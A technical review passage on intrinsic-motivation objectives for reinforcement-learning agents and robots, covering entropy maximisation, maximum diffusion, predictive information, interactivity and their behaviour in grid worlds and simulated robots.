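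When its energy was low, the entropy agent walked to the food with little or no randomness. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues varied the size of its energy store and found that it rarely ate when the store was large and ate much more often when it was small. They obtained a similar pattern from an agent with an explicit reward for food by changing how much weight it gave to entropy.

In the pursuit task, the agent was a mouse with a home that a cat could not enter. The only food was outside, in an arena with an obstacle in the middle. The cat moved at random with a bias towards the mouse. The mouse often lured the cat around the obstacle and then reached the unguarded food. It circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas up to 90 per cent of the reward agent's circuits were clockwise. When the mouse had plenty of energy, it ran from the cat, but when it was close to starvation,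 it risked capture to reach the food.

Another grid world contained a randomly moving pet and a fence that the agent could open or close with a lever. With v = 0, the fence was open about half the time. With v = 1, the agent almost always left it open, which the authors describe as a basic form of altruism. But the pet's position is part of the agent's state, so its random steps count as state entropy. The agent would have let the pet out whether or not the pet benefited, and any other source of noise behind the fence would have had the same effect.

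### The balancing pole and the quadruped

In the balancing pole, a standard control problem, a cart must keep a hinged pole from falling over. In this version, the agent chose among five forces and died if the cart hit the end of the track or the pole leaned more than 36 degrees. The reward agent kept the pole nearly upright. The entropy agent swung it from side to side, which the authors call dancing, and used far more of the permitted angles and positions. Adding random actions to the reward agent's behaviour did not make its movements comparably varied when the two agents had equal lifetimes.

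The largest test used a simulated four-legged body with eight motors, known as the ant. An agent died if its torso left a permitted range of heights. The ant has too many continuous states for an exact solution, so Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained neural networks with soft actor-critic, a standard method of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and set all external rewards to zero. The ant learned to stand, walk, jump and spin. It travelled further than the reward agent, which spent long periods without moving. When the ant could starve, it first went straight to the food and then made random excursions.

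For this body, the survival argument also requires that each further step add positive entropy. The ant's motor commands are continuous, so the sign of their entropy can depend on the choice of units, as with the distance sensor in the previous section. Uniformly random commands have 8 bits of entropy per step if each runs from −1 to 1, but −8 bits if each runs from −¼ to ¼. In the second case, surviving longer lowers the total entropy, so the ant should fall over at once.

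In a living state with n actions, action entropy is log₂ n minus the policy's divergence D from a uniform choice. The entropy agent thus receives log₂ n bits for being alive and loses D bits for departing from random behaviour. The reward agent is also rewarded for being alive, but has no incentive to vary its actions. The entropy agent's more variable movement therefore follows almost directly from the definition of its goal. The experiments also show that the same formula produces detours, food-seeking and balance, which is less obvious from the definition. These behaviours depend on the bits received for being alive. In the four-room world, an agent that minimised only D died very quickly.

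Later papers add more to the range of behaviour shown than to the rigour of the tests. In *Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*, agents in navigation tasks play with objects or use them as tools to reach larger regions. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, return to the ant and compare an entropy-maximising agent with one rewarded for its speed to the right. The entropy agent walks, jumps, turns and rotates, while the other settles on running to the right. A reward for speed in one direction could hardly produce anything else, so this comparison is weaker than the earlier one, in which the reward agent could move freely.

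### Useless actions, noise and the definition of death

Action entropy ignores what actions do, so an agent can prefer useless actions to useful ones. Suppose it can live in a cell with nine buttons that do nothing, or in a field where four actions lead to four different places. The cell offers log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits per step and the field offers 2 bits, so with v = 0 the agent moves into the cell and presses buttons at random. A positive v does not change this if both places are deterministic, because the state term is then zero in both.

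Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues deal with this by letting the set of actions depend on the state. Next to a wall, for example, their agents have no action for walking into it. They suggest that the available actions could correspond to affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment allows an animal to do, but they leave open how an agent would discover them. When they gave the agent nine actions in every living state of the four-room world, its behaviour changed, so the designer's choice of available actions partly determines what the agent pursues.

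Noise is a problem when v is positive. In a version of the four-room world, one room moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell whatever action the agent took, and the agent spent more time there as v increased. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that a sufficiently far-sighted agent leaves such a room because it cannot reliably reach food there, and the time it spent there did fall as γ rose. They add that people also watch meaningless noise under some conditions, so a theory of behaviour should allow for both attraction to noise and avoidance of it.

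The reply works only where noise threatens survival. In the four-symbol example the agent cannot die. If it picks its three actions at random, it earns 1.58u bits per step on the ring and 1.58u + 2v in the noise room. The discount multiplies both by the same factor, so for any positive v the agent prefers the noise room however far ahead it looks. Agents can prefer noise even when it threatens survival. When one half of the track in the pole-balancing task was made unreliable, agents with a larger v spent more time there, which in some settings made their lives much shorter. If v can be chosen to fit either attraction to noise or avoidance of it, neither observation tests the theory unless something else fixes v in advance.

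The modeller also decides which states are absorbing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge the importance of this choice, writing that a reward function specifies what an agent should accomplish, while absorbing states specify what it should not do, and that the agent makes up its own goals within those limits. Starvation is a natural absorbing state, since a body without energy cannot act. A fallen ant, however, could still move its legs. If falling did not end the run, the ant could get the same action entropy by thrashing about on its back and would have no reason to learn to stand. Ending the run when the ant falls therefore encourages it to stay upright, much as a penalty for falling would.

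### Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning

A robot can send highly random commands to its motors and still hardly move, because its weight, joints and friction absorb them. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) describe the consequence for learning in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*: most learning algorithms assume that each example is independent of the others, but every movement of a robot limits where it can be next, so its data are strongly correlated, and collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem.

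Berrueta and colleagues, in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023), reward variety in the sequence of states the body passes through, not in the commands. Suppose a vehicle moves the full commanded distance forwards but only a hundredth of it sideways. If random commands are spread equally in both directions, their entropy is the same as for a vehicle that responds fully in both, but the entropy of the resulting movement is lower by log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. For normally distributed movements, doubling the spread in either direction adds 1 bit, however small the spread was. An agent that maximises movement entropy therefore has a reason to work hard at the direction in which its body responds poorly.

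The aim is for the agent's movement to resemble diffusion, the random spreading of particles in a fluid, as closely as its body allows. Such movement can be ergodic, meaning that one long run visits states in the same proportions as the average over many runs. The agent that stays in its first cell on the ring is therefore not ergodic. According to Sun and colleagues, formal results show that ergodic, diffusion-driven movement reduces or even removes the correlations in a robot's data.

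Maximum diffusion keeps an external reward and adds an adjustable weight on the entropy of movement to aid exploration. Berrueta and colleagues tested it on a point mass in the plane and on three simulated bodies: a swimmer, the ant and a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. They compared it with soft actor-critic, which rewards random commands, and with a planner that tries out action sequences in a learned model of the body. The planner used the same model and search settings as maximum diffusion, so that comparison nearly isolates the effect of the exploration term. All but one of the differences between maximum diffusion and the other methods were statistically significant.

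Rewarding varied states removes the appeal of useless actions, but not that of noise. The uncertainty about the next state splits into a part that the agent's actions control and a part that they do not:

H(W′ | w) = I(A; W′ | w) + H(W′ | w, a),

where the last term is an average over the actions. The 1.58 bits that random actions produce on the ring are all due to the agent's own choices. None of the 2 bits in the noise room are, yet the total there is higher.

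## Predictive information, by sliding window and by block

Predictive information is the mutual information between the past and the future of a stream of readings, so it counts only the variety in the future that could have been predicted from the past. Path entropy and sensation entropy count all uncertainty about the future as a gain, which is why both rank the noise room first. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, developed predictive information as a measure of complexity for any stream of data, with or without an agent. They argue that an observation is useful to an organism only if it carries information about the future, because the organism acts after it observes.

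### The information shared by past and future

Let H(n) be the entropy of n consecutive readings from a stationary stream. The information that n past readings carry about the next m is

I(n; m) = H(n) + H(m) − H(n + m).

For the four policies of the four-symbol example, this gives the same value whatever the lengths n and m:

| Policy | H(n), in bits | Entropy of the next reading | Its entropy given the last reading | Predictive information |
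|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (dark room) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N (noise room) | 2n | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C (clockwise) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| R (random walk) | n + 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Any part of the entropy that grows in proportion to the length of the record cancels out of the predictive information. In the noise room, for example, 2n + 2m − 2(n + m) = 0. In *Predictive Information*, Bialek and Tishby describe predictability as the deviation from proportional growth. Most of a long record is therefore useless for prediction. After 100 steps of policy R, the agent has received 101 bits, but only 1 bit helps predict the future, namely whether the next cell is odd or even.

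When both windows cover the whole stream, predictive information has two older names. *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* (2013) traces "excess entropy" to Crutchfield and Young in 1989 and "effective measure complexity" to Grassberger in 1986. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) interprets this quantity as the extra information needed to describe the two halves of a sequence separately instead of together.

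For single readings, predictive information is the difference

I(S; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | S).

The first term is the variety of the next reading and the second is its unpredictability. An agent in the dark scores 0 because its readings do not vary, and an agent in the noise scores 0 because it cannot predict its readings. To score well, an agent must produce many different readings in a predictable order. *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* calls the two effects diversity and compliance.

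The protection against darkness can fail when averaging over runs. As with occupancy entropy, an agent that enters the ring at a random cell and stays there scores 2 bits when the measure is computed over many runs, as much as policy C, but 0 within any single run.

The same effect can make predictive information infinite. Suppose someone draws the bias of a coin at random and then tosses the coin forever. As an observer sees more tosses, they learn the bias and predict later tosses better. Bialek and colleagues show that for a rule with K unknown parameters, the predictive information of n observations grows as (K/2) log₂ n, so quadrupling the number of observations adds one bit per parameter. Once the bias is known, the tosses are independent and the predictive information is 0. An agent could therefore raise its average score by making a random choice at the start and sticking to it. A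 designer who wants to reward varied behaviour should compute predictive information from single runs.

### One-step, sliding and block-wise functionals

To serve as an agent's goal over a whole run, predictive information needs a rule for which windows to compare and how often. The one-step functional compares each reading with the next:

Σₜ γᵗ I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁).

Sliding mutual information compares a window of the last n readings with a window of the next n, and does so afresh at every step:

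Σₜ γᵗ I(Sₜ₋ₙ₊₁, …, Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁, …, Sₜ₊ₙ),

where t = 0 is the first moment at which the agent has n readings behind it. The one-step functional is the case n = 1. Block-wise mutual information instead cuts the stream into consecutive blocks B₀, B₁ and so on, each of n readings, and compares neighbouring blocks:

Σₖ γⁿᵏ I(Bₖ; Bₖ₊₁).

"Sliding" and "block-wise" are not standard names for these functionals. The sliding version is closest to the intrinsic reward of Montúfar and colleagues. At every step, they recompute the mutual information between one reading and the next, using the last 100 readings only to estimate the frequencies.

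For policy R with γ = 0.9 and n = 5, each comparison is worth 1 bit. The sliding sum is 10 bits, and the block sum is 1 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁰ + …, or about 2.4 bits. Policy C scores twice as much, 20 and about 4.9 bits. For any stationary stream with these settings, the sliding sum is about 4.1 times the block sum, so the two functionals rank stationary policies identically.

The sliding-window and block sums can disagree when the agent's behaviour follows a clock. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin every fifth step to decide whether a lamp is on or off, and leaves the lamp alone in between. If each block starts with a new toss, neighbouring blocks are independent and the block sum is 0. The sliding windows also meet at the other four steps, where the lamp keeps its state and the two windows share 1 bit, so the sliding sum is about 7.6 bits. If the designer starts the blocks one reading later,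 every boundary falls between two tosses and the block sum rises to 2.4 bits, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Block-wise mutual information takes less computation, but it can miss structure inside the blocks.

### Why window length matters

In the stream 1, 1, 2, 2, repeated forever from a random starting point, the next reading is equally likely to be 1 or 2, whether the current one is 1 or 2. The one-step mutual information is therefore 0 bits, the same as for a fair coin. But two consecutive readings determine the exact position in the cycle. For example, the pair 1, 1 is always followed by 2, 2, and the pair 1, 2 by 2, 1. The four possible pairs are equally frequent and each determines the next pair, so adjacent windows of two readings share log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

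*Synchronizing to Periodicity* gives a formula that shows where the information was hidden. It takes the uncertainty about the next reading when the observer knows no earlier readings, then one, then two, and so on, subtracts the entropy rate from each, and adds up the results. For the repeating sequence 1, 1, 2, 2, the uncertainty is 1 bit with no earlier readings, still 1 bit with one, and 0 with two. The entropy rate is 0, so the total is 2 bits.

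*The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) shows that if the next reading depends only on the last R readings, two adjacent windows of R readings capture all the predictive information. For a reactive policy on the ring, R is 1 because the sensor shows the current cell and the agent uses nothing else, so one-step mutual information captures all of it. An agent needs memory to produce 1, 1, 2, 2 on the ring, since it must sometimes stay on cell 1 and sometimes leave it. One-step mutual information is therefore a poor measure for agents with memory and for worlds in which the sensor does not reveal the state.

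Longer windows need more data. With four symbols there are 1,024 possible windows of five readings, so in a record of 100 readings from the noise room, nearly every window occurs only once. An agent that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities would find that nearly every past window had exactly one future, and would estimate more than 6 bits of predictive information when the true value is 0. With single readings, the average error for a record of the same length is only about 0.07 bits. An agent with long windows and a short record could mistake the noise room for the most predictable place it can visit. Montúfar and colleagues keep the error small by using single readings and treating each of their robot's sensors separately.

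### Still's objective for interactive learning

All these functionals measure how predictable the stream is in principle, to an observer who remembers every reading in the window. Still (2009), in *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning*, asks how well the agent itself can predict, and charges it for the means. At each decision the agent has a history of past observations, from which it draws two things: an internal state M, which summarises the history, and an action A. It then chooses both rules to maximise

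I(M, A; future) − λ I(M; history) − μ I(A; history).

The first term is the agent's predictive power, the amount by which knowing M and A reduces uncertainty about future observations. The second is a penalty on memory, which grows as the summary becomes more detailed and shares more information with the history. The third is a penalty on control, which grows as the agent tailors its actions more closely to that history. The weights λ and μ set the penalty per bit.

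Still derives the form of the best policy. The probability of an action after a given history is

P(a) 2^(−E/μ) / Z,

where P(a) is the overall frequency of the action, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and E is a difference between two divergences:

E = D(actual future ‖ future predicted from M and a) − D(actual future ‖ average future).

Here "actual future" means the distribution of future observations given the full history and the action. If the summary is random, the first divergence is an average over M. The agent prefers actions with low E. The first divergence, which Still associates with control, is small when the action leads to what the agent's summary predicts. The second, which Still associates with exploration, is large when the action leads to something unlike the usual course of events.

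Policy C illustrates both divergences when the future is a single reading. The next reading is certain given the history, while the average distribution is uniform over four symbols, so the exploration divergence is 2 bits. If M records the current cell, the prediction is exact, so the control divergence is 0 and E = −2. If M records only whether the cell is odd or even, the agent can narrow the next cell down to two, so the control divergence is 1 bit and E = −1. On average, −E equals the predictive power, so an agent that explores without being able to predict the result gains nothing. Both divergences are 0 in the dark room and in the noise room.

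Exploration and control must therefore be balanced, even when the policy is deterministic. In much of reinforcement learning, an agent explores by adding randomness to the policy it believes to be best. Still's optimal policy becomes deterministic as μ approaches 0, yet the exploration term stays in the formula. Policy C likewise explores deterministically, visiting every cell without random actions.

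Two features of the derivation limit what it establishes about long-run behaviour. It considers one intervention at a time, and Still leaves planning several actions in a row to later work. It also holds the frequencies of the histories fixed when it varies the policy. But Marzen (2025), in *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners*, points out that an agent's actions change all its later observations, and so the histories it will have.

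### The objection from periodic loops

Marzen also objects to the behaviour this objective produces. She writes that when memory and control carry little penalty, maximising predictive power usually produces large periodic loops, because such loops have high mutual information between past and future. When the penalties are very large, the agent ignores its history and acts as if tossing a biased coin. Neither behaviour resembles an animal's, and Marzen regards the low-penalty case as the relevant one for higher organisms.

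The objection holds for plain predictive information. A stream that repeats after p readings has log₂ p bits of predictive information, which is the information about the current position in the loop. Policy C repeats after four readings and scores 2 bits. In the one-step version no behaviour can score higher, because the next reading has at most 2 bits of entropy. If the score comes from single runs, only C, which circles clockwise, and its anticlockwise mirror image reach that maximum.

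With longer windows and a memory, the agent can score higher by going round more slowly. If it stays in each cell for k readings before moving on, the loop has 4k readings and yields 2 + log₂ k bits, provided the windows hold at least k readings. With k = 1,000 the agent scores about 12 bits, six times as much as C, while its sensor shows the same symbol a thousand times in a row. An objective meant to drive the agent out of the dark therefore rewards it for staying almost still and counting readings.

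*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* notes that excess entropy is log₂ p for every process of period p, so it cannot distinguish a monotonous loop from an intricate one of the same length.

Still's predictive power differs somewhat because it treats the agent's action as known. Under policy R, the cell and the coin toss determine the next reading, so R scores 2 bits, the same as C. Loops therefore have no advantage over a random walk on the ring when the agent need only predict one reading ahead. If it must predict far ahead, R still scores 2 bits but the slow tour scores 2 + log₂ k, and Marzen's conclusion holds again.

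#### Memory costs, short windows and bodily constraints

Still's objective penalises memory, but the penalty never favours loops of moderate length. An agent that keeps track of its exact place in a loop of p steps stores log₂ p bits and predicts log₂ p bits, so its score before the control penalty is (1 − λ) log₂ p. Longer loops therefore score higher when λ is below 1, and when λ is above 1 the agent does best to store nothing, because each stored bit subtracts more from the score than it can add. The control penalty does not rule out long loops on the ring either. On the slow tour with k = 1,000, the agent almost always chooses "stay", so its actions share only about 0.01 bits with its history. A fixed limit on memory does restrict loop length, since an agent with room for 3 bits can keep its place in a loop of at most eight steps.

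Marzen's solution replaces predictive power with external reward and keeps the penalties on information. Her agent maximises total reward minus one penalty for information passing from history to memory and another for information passing from memory to action. This removes the incentive to run in loops for their own sake, but it gives up the aim of an objective that needs no reward.

Short windows also limit the score, because two windows cannot share more information than either contains. On the ring, each reading must be the same as the last or next to it, so there are 4 × 3⁴ = 324 possible windows of five readings. The sliding score with n = 5 is therefore at most log₂ 324, or about 8.3 bits. An agent with enough memory can reach that limit by repeating a loop of 324 readings in which each possible window occurs exactly once. The maximiser is still a loop, although short windows limit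 its length. Over only a few steps, the agent's path would look like a random walk with three equally likely actions.

Another response is that a real body could not sustain such loops. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, observe that predictive information and similar objectives include the benefits of order but not the energy it requires. They favour a ratio of predictability gained to work done. On the ring, however, merely subtracting a fixed penalty for each move would make the problem worse, because the slow tour moves only once every k steps.

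Depletion is a more promising constraint. Belikov proposes an experiment in which limited resources make otherwise stable patterns of behaviour unsustainable. An agent that always fed at the same place would exhaust it and have to move on. Belikov reports no results. If the resources grow back, the agent could sustain a long enough loop through several feeding places, so the outcome would depend on how regular the environment is.

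### Interactivity

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related objective that distinguishes between loops of equal length. Its agent is part of the world's computation. The paper's example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it could in principle run an agent, with the surrounding cells as its environment. Such an agent always has less capacity than its world.

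Their objective, interactivity, replaces entropy with algorithmic complexity. The complexity K(x) of a sequence x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. The interactivity of an agent over the next T steps is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where behaviour means the agent's inputs and outputs together. The form is the same as for predictive information, variety minus unpredictability, but the definition applies to a single sequence and needs no probabilities. An agent that picks a cell at random and stays there therefore gets almost nothing, because a very short program can print the same symbol over and over.

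The slow tour also scores little, since a program needs only the rule and the number k. By contrast, an agent that memorises a list of 1,000 random symbols and replays it forever has predictive information of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, but interactivity close to 2,000 bits. This is because no short program can produce the list from scratch, while a short one can copy it from the past. Interactivity thus favours intricate loops over monotonous ones, but it does not exclude loops. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's maximum interactivity has upper and lower bounds that depend on its capacity, so a larger agent can always use its extra capacity to score more.

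No general method can compute algorithmic complexity, so prediction error replaces it. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. At a given moment, one copy of the predictor stops learning and another continues. The score is the frozen copy's summed squared error minus the learning copy's. This version also handles the replayed list. Once the predictor has learned the list perfectly, both copies make the same predictions and the score falls to 0. The agent has to keep finding behaviour that it cannot yet predict but can learn to predict, and it becomes suboptimal as soon as it stops learning.

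Lewandowski and colleagues tested the approximation on agents that observed only their own actions. The predictor was linear, and the policy was either a deep linear network or a deep network with nonlinear ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The ReLU networks soon lost their interactivity and produced actions with no predictable structure. The linear networks sustained it, and their actions followed a slowly changing wave. Adding layers to the linear networks raised their interactivity considerably, and widening the layers raised it a little. The linear predictor may have favoured linear policies, since the agent scored only for patterns that a linear rule could predict.

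The agents in this test had no outside world to explore. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that interactivity could serve as an additional reward in ordinary environments, where it might encourage exploration. The agent would then have to learn either a model of its environment, to predict how its own learning would go, or a direct estimate of interactivity. They also speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including one that maximises reward.

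## Robots driven by predictive information, alone and with a reward

Researchers have tried predictive information on robots since 2008, mostly in simulation and in its one-step form, the mutual information between one sensor reading and the next. Ay, Bertschinger, Der and co-authors began with two-wheeled robots in *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots* (2008). *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) describes these robots' controller as one neuron per wheel. The neuron takes the wheel's speed s, multiplies it by a feedback strength f, and sends tanh(f s) to the motor as the next speed. The function tanh is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1.

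If f is below 1, any movement dies away. If f is well above 1, the wheel keeps turning in one direction and hardly anything can reverse it. Just above 1, the wheel still holds its direction, but a push or a collision can reverse it. Predictive information is highest there, because the wheel turns both ways over time but its next speed is easy to predict. Ay and his co-authors also derived a learning rule that finds this value of f. The rule is equivalent to one from homeokinesis, an earlier principle for robots that organise their own movement, so the same behaviour has more than one theoretical justification.

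### Chains of robots with split and combined controllers

Zahedi and colleagues dropped the assumptions that the 2008 rule makes about the world and its noise. They simulated a single robot and chains of three and five robots in an empty arena of eight by eight metres. Each robot was 10 cm across and had two wheels, and hinges connected the robots in a chain. A controller received the actual speed of its wheel or wheels and set the desired speed, each rounded to one of four values. The controllers could not communicate, so one could influence another only by pulling on the chain.

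In the split design, each wheel had its own controller, with a 4 × 4 table of policy probabilities. In the combined design, one controller ran both wheels of a robot, with a 16 × 16 table. Ten times per simulated second, each controller updated its reading frequencies and its estimate of δ(s′ | s, a). It then used these to calculate how I(S; S′) would change if each action became slightly more probable, and adjusted the policy to increase I(S; S′). The calculation treats the reading frequencies as fixed, although a new policy changes them, so the rule only approximates the true gradient.

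A single robot with split controllers reached 1.80 of a possible 2 bits of predictive information per wheel, largely by jittering. While the robot drove in one direction, each wheel alternated between a faster and a slower speed, and from the slower speed the wheel reversed about one time in twenty. If all four speeds, two in each direction, are equally frequent, this pattern alone yields almost 1.9 bits. The jittering is a small-scale example of the periodic loops that Marzen objects to.

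Zahedi and colleagues measured the chains' coordination indirectly, by how much ground each chain covered, because a chain travels only if most of its wheels pull the same way. They divided the arena into 400 squares and computed the entropy of the middle robot's position, both over the whole run and over a short sliding window. Every configuration eventually covered the arena. The chain of five robots with ten split controllers was the first to explore well, followed by the chain of three with six. Both did better than chains of the same length with combined controllers, hence the paper's title, "Higher coordination with less control".

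The split chains also had more predictive information. Measured per robot with 30 speed values per wheel, it was 2.25 bits for three robots and 2.39 for five, compared with 1.59 and 1.70 under combined control. But a single robot with split control had 4.01 bits without any other robots to coordinate with, so predictive information is not itself a measure of coordination. Zahedi and colleagues warn that an increase in it does not show how the behaviour has changed.

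Zahedi and colleagues attribute the coordination to the chain's resistance to reversals by single controllers. At top speed in the chain of three, each controller keeps its direction with a probability of about 0.6. If only one controller reverses, the others drag its wheel along, so its sensor still shows the old direction and it soon returns to that direction. They estimate that the whole chain reverses with probability 0.4⁴, or about 1 in 39 per step, because four controllers must switch together. That figure is for four particular controllers. If any four of the six are enough and they switch independently, the probability is about 18 per cent, so the chain's inertia probably contributes as well.

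Split control makes good policies easier to find, although a combined controller can do anything that two split controllers can. When Zahedi and colleagues built a combined controller from the single robot's two split ones and let it learn for another million steps, its policy hardly changed and its predictive information stayed at the maximum. Combined controllers that learned from scratch had got stuck at poorer solutions. Zahedi and colleagues suggest, but did not prove, that the smaller set of policies available to split controllers happens to exclude many of these solutions. Coordination also depended on how finely speeds were rounded, and got worse with more than eight values per wheel.

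### Predictive information over a short window

The learning steps in these experiments shrink until the behaviour settles. Martius and colleagues wanted robots that keep developing new behaviour. A stationary average is unsuitable for such robots because their behaviour changes before they have enough readings to estimate its predictive information.

Long-run averages can also misdescribe what a robot does during an experiment. A wheel with strong feedback runs forwards and backwards equally often in the long run, but it may hold its direction for so long that it only runs forwards during the experiment.

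Their alternative is time-local predictive information,

I(Sₜ; Sₜ₋₁ | Sₜ₋τ = s),

where s is the reading that the robot actually had τ steps ago. Imagine restarting the robot many times from that reading, with different noise each time. The measure is the information that the second-last reading then carries about the last. It needs no long-run frequencies, only a model of what can happen over a few steps. With τ = 1 it is always zero, because the second-last reading is then the known starting point, so Martius and colleagues use τ = 2 in their experiments.

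Conditioning on the start lowers policy C's score in the four-symbol example from 2 bits to 0, because the starting cell already determines the next two readings. Policy R also scores 0, because its position after two steps is uncertain by 1 bit whether or not the cell in between is known. An agent that picks among left, right and stay at random scores 0.39 bits. The time-local measure therefore does not reward an agent for knowing its place in a loop. This removes the incentive to run in ever longer loops, but it also means that a deterministic tour scores 0 unless noise disturbs it.

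Real sensors always have some noise, and the local linear approximation is about what happens to it. Let ψ(s) be the robot's prediction of the reading that follows s under its current policy, and ξ the prediction error. The robot starts from the reading two steps ago, predicts both later readings, and compares them with the actual ones:

- e₁ = sₜ₋₁ − ψ(sₜ₋₂)
- e₂ = sₜ − ψ(ψ(sₜ₋₂))

If the errors are small, then e₂ ≈ L e₁ + ξₜ, where L is the matrix of slopes of ψ and shows how strongly a small change in each reading affects the next readings. If the errors are also normally distributed, the time-local predictive information is

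½ log₂ ( |Cov(e₂)| / |Cov(ξ)| ),

where Cov is the covariance matrix and the bars denote its determinant. For a single sensor this reduces to ½ log₂(1 + L²). The score is 0 bits when L = 0, half a bit when L = 1 and about 1.7 bits when L = 3, however weak the noise is. The robot raises its score by making small disturbances grow.

Martius and colleagues then leave the noise covariance, Cov(ξ), out of the learning rule because they assume that the noise does not depend on the controller. But that term represents how unpredictable the next reading is. Without it, the rule rewards only variety, and the robot's movements stay predictable only because its controller is so simple.

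### The update rule

The controller is one layer of neurons, a = tanh(F s + b), with a matrix F of connection strengths and a bias b for each motor. A linear model predicts the next reading as V a + U s + c. At every time step the robot does the following:

1. It computes the deviations e₁ and e₂.
2. It multiplies e₂ by the inverse of its covariance matrix. This gives more weight to a deviation in a sensor that normally deviates little.
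3. It passes the result backwards through V and the slopes of the tanh functions. Each motor i thus receives a number mᵢ, its share in the deviation.
4. It changes the connection from sensor j to motor i by η(mᵢ e₁ⱼ − gᵢ aᵢ sⱼ) and the bias by −η gᵢ aᵢ. Here η is the learning rate and gᵢ = 2 mᵢ (F e₁)ᵢ.
5. It corrects V, U and c to reduce the latest prediction error.

The term mᵢ e₁ⱼ strengthens the connections through which a disturbance grew. On its own, it would drive the motors to their limits, where tanh is flat and the motors no longer respond to the sensors. The term gᵢ aᵢ sⱼ counteracts this, and together the two terms keep each motor in the range where it responds most strongly.

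The effect is visible in the single wheel. While the wheel runs forwards, its reading is positive and the rule lowers the bias until forward motion is no longer stable and the wheel reverses. The bias then rises until the wheel reverses again. The wheel never settles at a maximum of predictive information and explores without random numbers. Martius and colleagues consider this an advantage because they think an agent that relies on a random number generator is not really autonomous.

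The rule is only loosely connected to the original objective. It replaces an average over many runs with a single run, which is exact only for very small learning rates, but the robots learn at higher rates. Martius and colleagues call the rule a rough approximation.

### The band and the humanoid

The first large test used a flexible band of rigid segments with 18 joints, each controlled by a separate neuron. The motors were too weak to pull the band into a circle, so it could not simply roll away. No fixed controller settings produced much movement. When the biases adapted fast enough, the band started to roll. It climbed over an obstacle, turned back at a wall, and stopped when the experimenters switched the adaptation off.

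The other body was a humanoid with 17 joints. Its only sensors measured the joint angles, and one controller ran all the joints. Martius and colleagues placed it on flat ground, on a bungee-like spring, on a high bar and in a narrow pit, with three slightly different starting poses in each place. Each run lasted 40 simulated minutes. All runs started with the same controller and followed the same rule, but the connection strengths afterwards fell into groups by environment, whatever the starting pose.

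Martius and colleagues also wanted to show that the behaviour was complex. Standard methods for finding the dimension of a system's movement worked poorly because the behaviour changed too quickly, so the team cut the record into pieces and counted how many principal components, or independent patterns of joint movement, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in each piece. Short pieces needed few components and longer pieces needed more, which suggests that the behaviour was a succession of simple coordinated movements. An adapting controller also produced movement with more dimensions than one with its learning rate set to zero.

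But pure noise has the highest possible dimension on this measure, so a high dimension does not indicate coordination. Much of the remaining evidence is video. The humanoid on the ground and the one on the spring looked quite different, yet their controllers were fairly similar. No comparison with another exploration method shows how much of the variety depends on predictive information.

### A bonus for predictive information

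Designers usually want a robot to perform a particular task, and *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* tests whether predictive information helps it do so. The robots received the task reward plus a bonus for predictive information, which the paper expresses as a percentage of the largest possible task reward. The learning method made random changes to the controller, compared the total scores of whole trial runs, and moved the controller towards the changes that scored higher.

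One task was to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. The cart received a reward only when the pole was within 5 degrees of upright, and the reward was larger near the centre of the track. Bonuses between 1.25 and 5 per cent all sped up learning during the first 4,000 updates. After that, average performance without a bonus overtook average performance with the 5 per cent bonus, while the smallest bonus stayed slightly ahead. None of these differences was statistically significant over 100 runs per setting. A bonus for the entropy of the pole's angle did better, improving both the speed of learning and the final result at every weight.

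In another task, a six-legged robot had to walk as far as possible on level ground. Its controller suited the task, and even small improvements in walking earned more reward. The robot learned well within 250 updates, and neither bonus made any difference.

The last task was harder. A six-legged robot had to climb out of a walled trap and received no reward until it was outside. Its controller had 156 parameters, compared with 32 for the walking task, and no built-in structure. The number of updates it needed to get 5 metres beyond the trap was, on average over 30 runs:

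| Height of the wall | No bonus | Bonus of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The early advantage grew with task difficulty. In the long run, however, robots with a bonus did no better than those without one, and often did worse. Entropy gave much the same results as predictive information.

According to the paper, small changes to an untrained controller rarely affect a sparse reward, so the reward gives the search little guidance. A bonus for varied readings keeps the robot moving until it happens to earn some reward. Later the bonus interferes with the task because it never shrinks. With a 5 per cent bonus, the cart does best to give up as much as 5 per cent of the maximum reward if it gains enough predictive information by doing so, and a perfectly still pole provides none. The paper suggests reducing the bonus's weight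 over time, an approach it had avoided because the drive was meant to be permanent.

### Multiplying the two rewards

Montúfar and colleagues obtained a better result with Svenja, a simulated six-legged robot with 24 motorised degrees of freedom and legs of unequal length and weight. The task reward was forward speed. They multiplied speed and predictive information:

r = (speed^ξ × information^(1 − ξ))².

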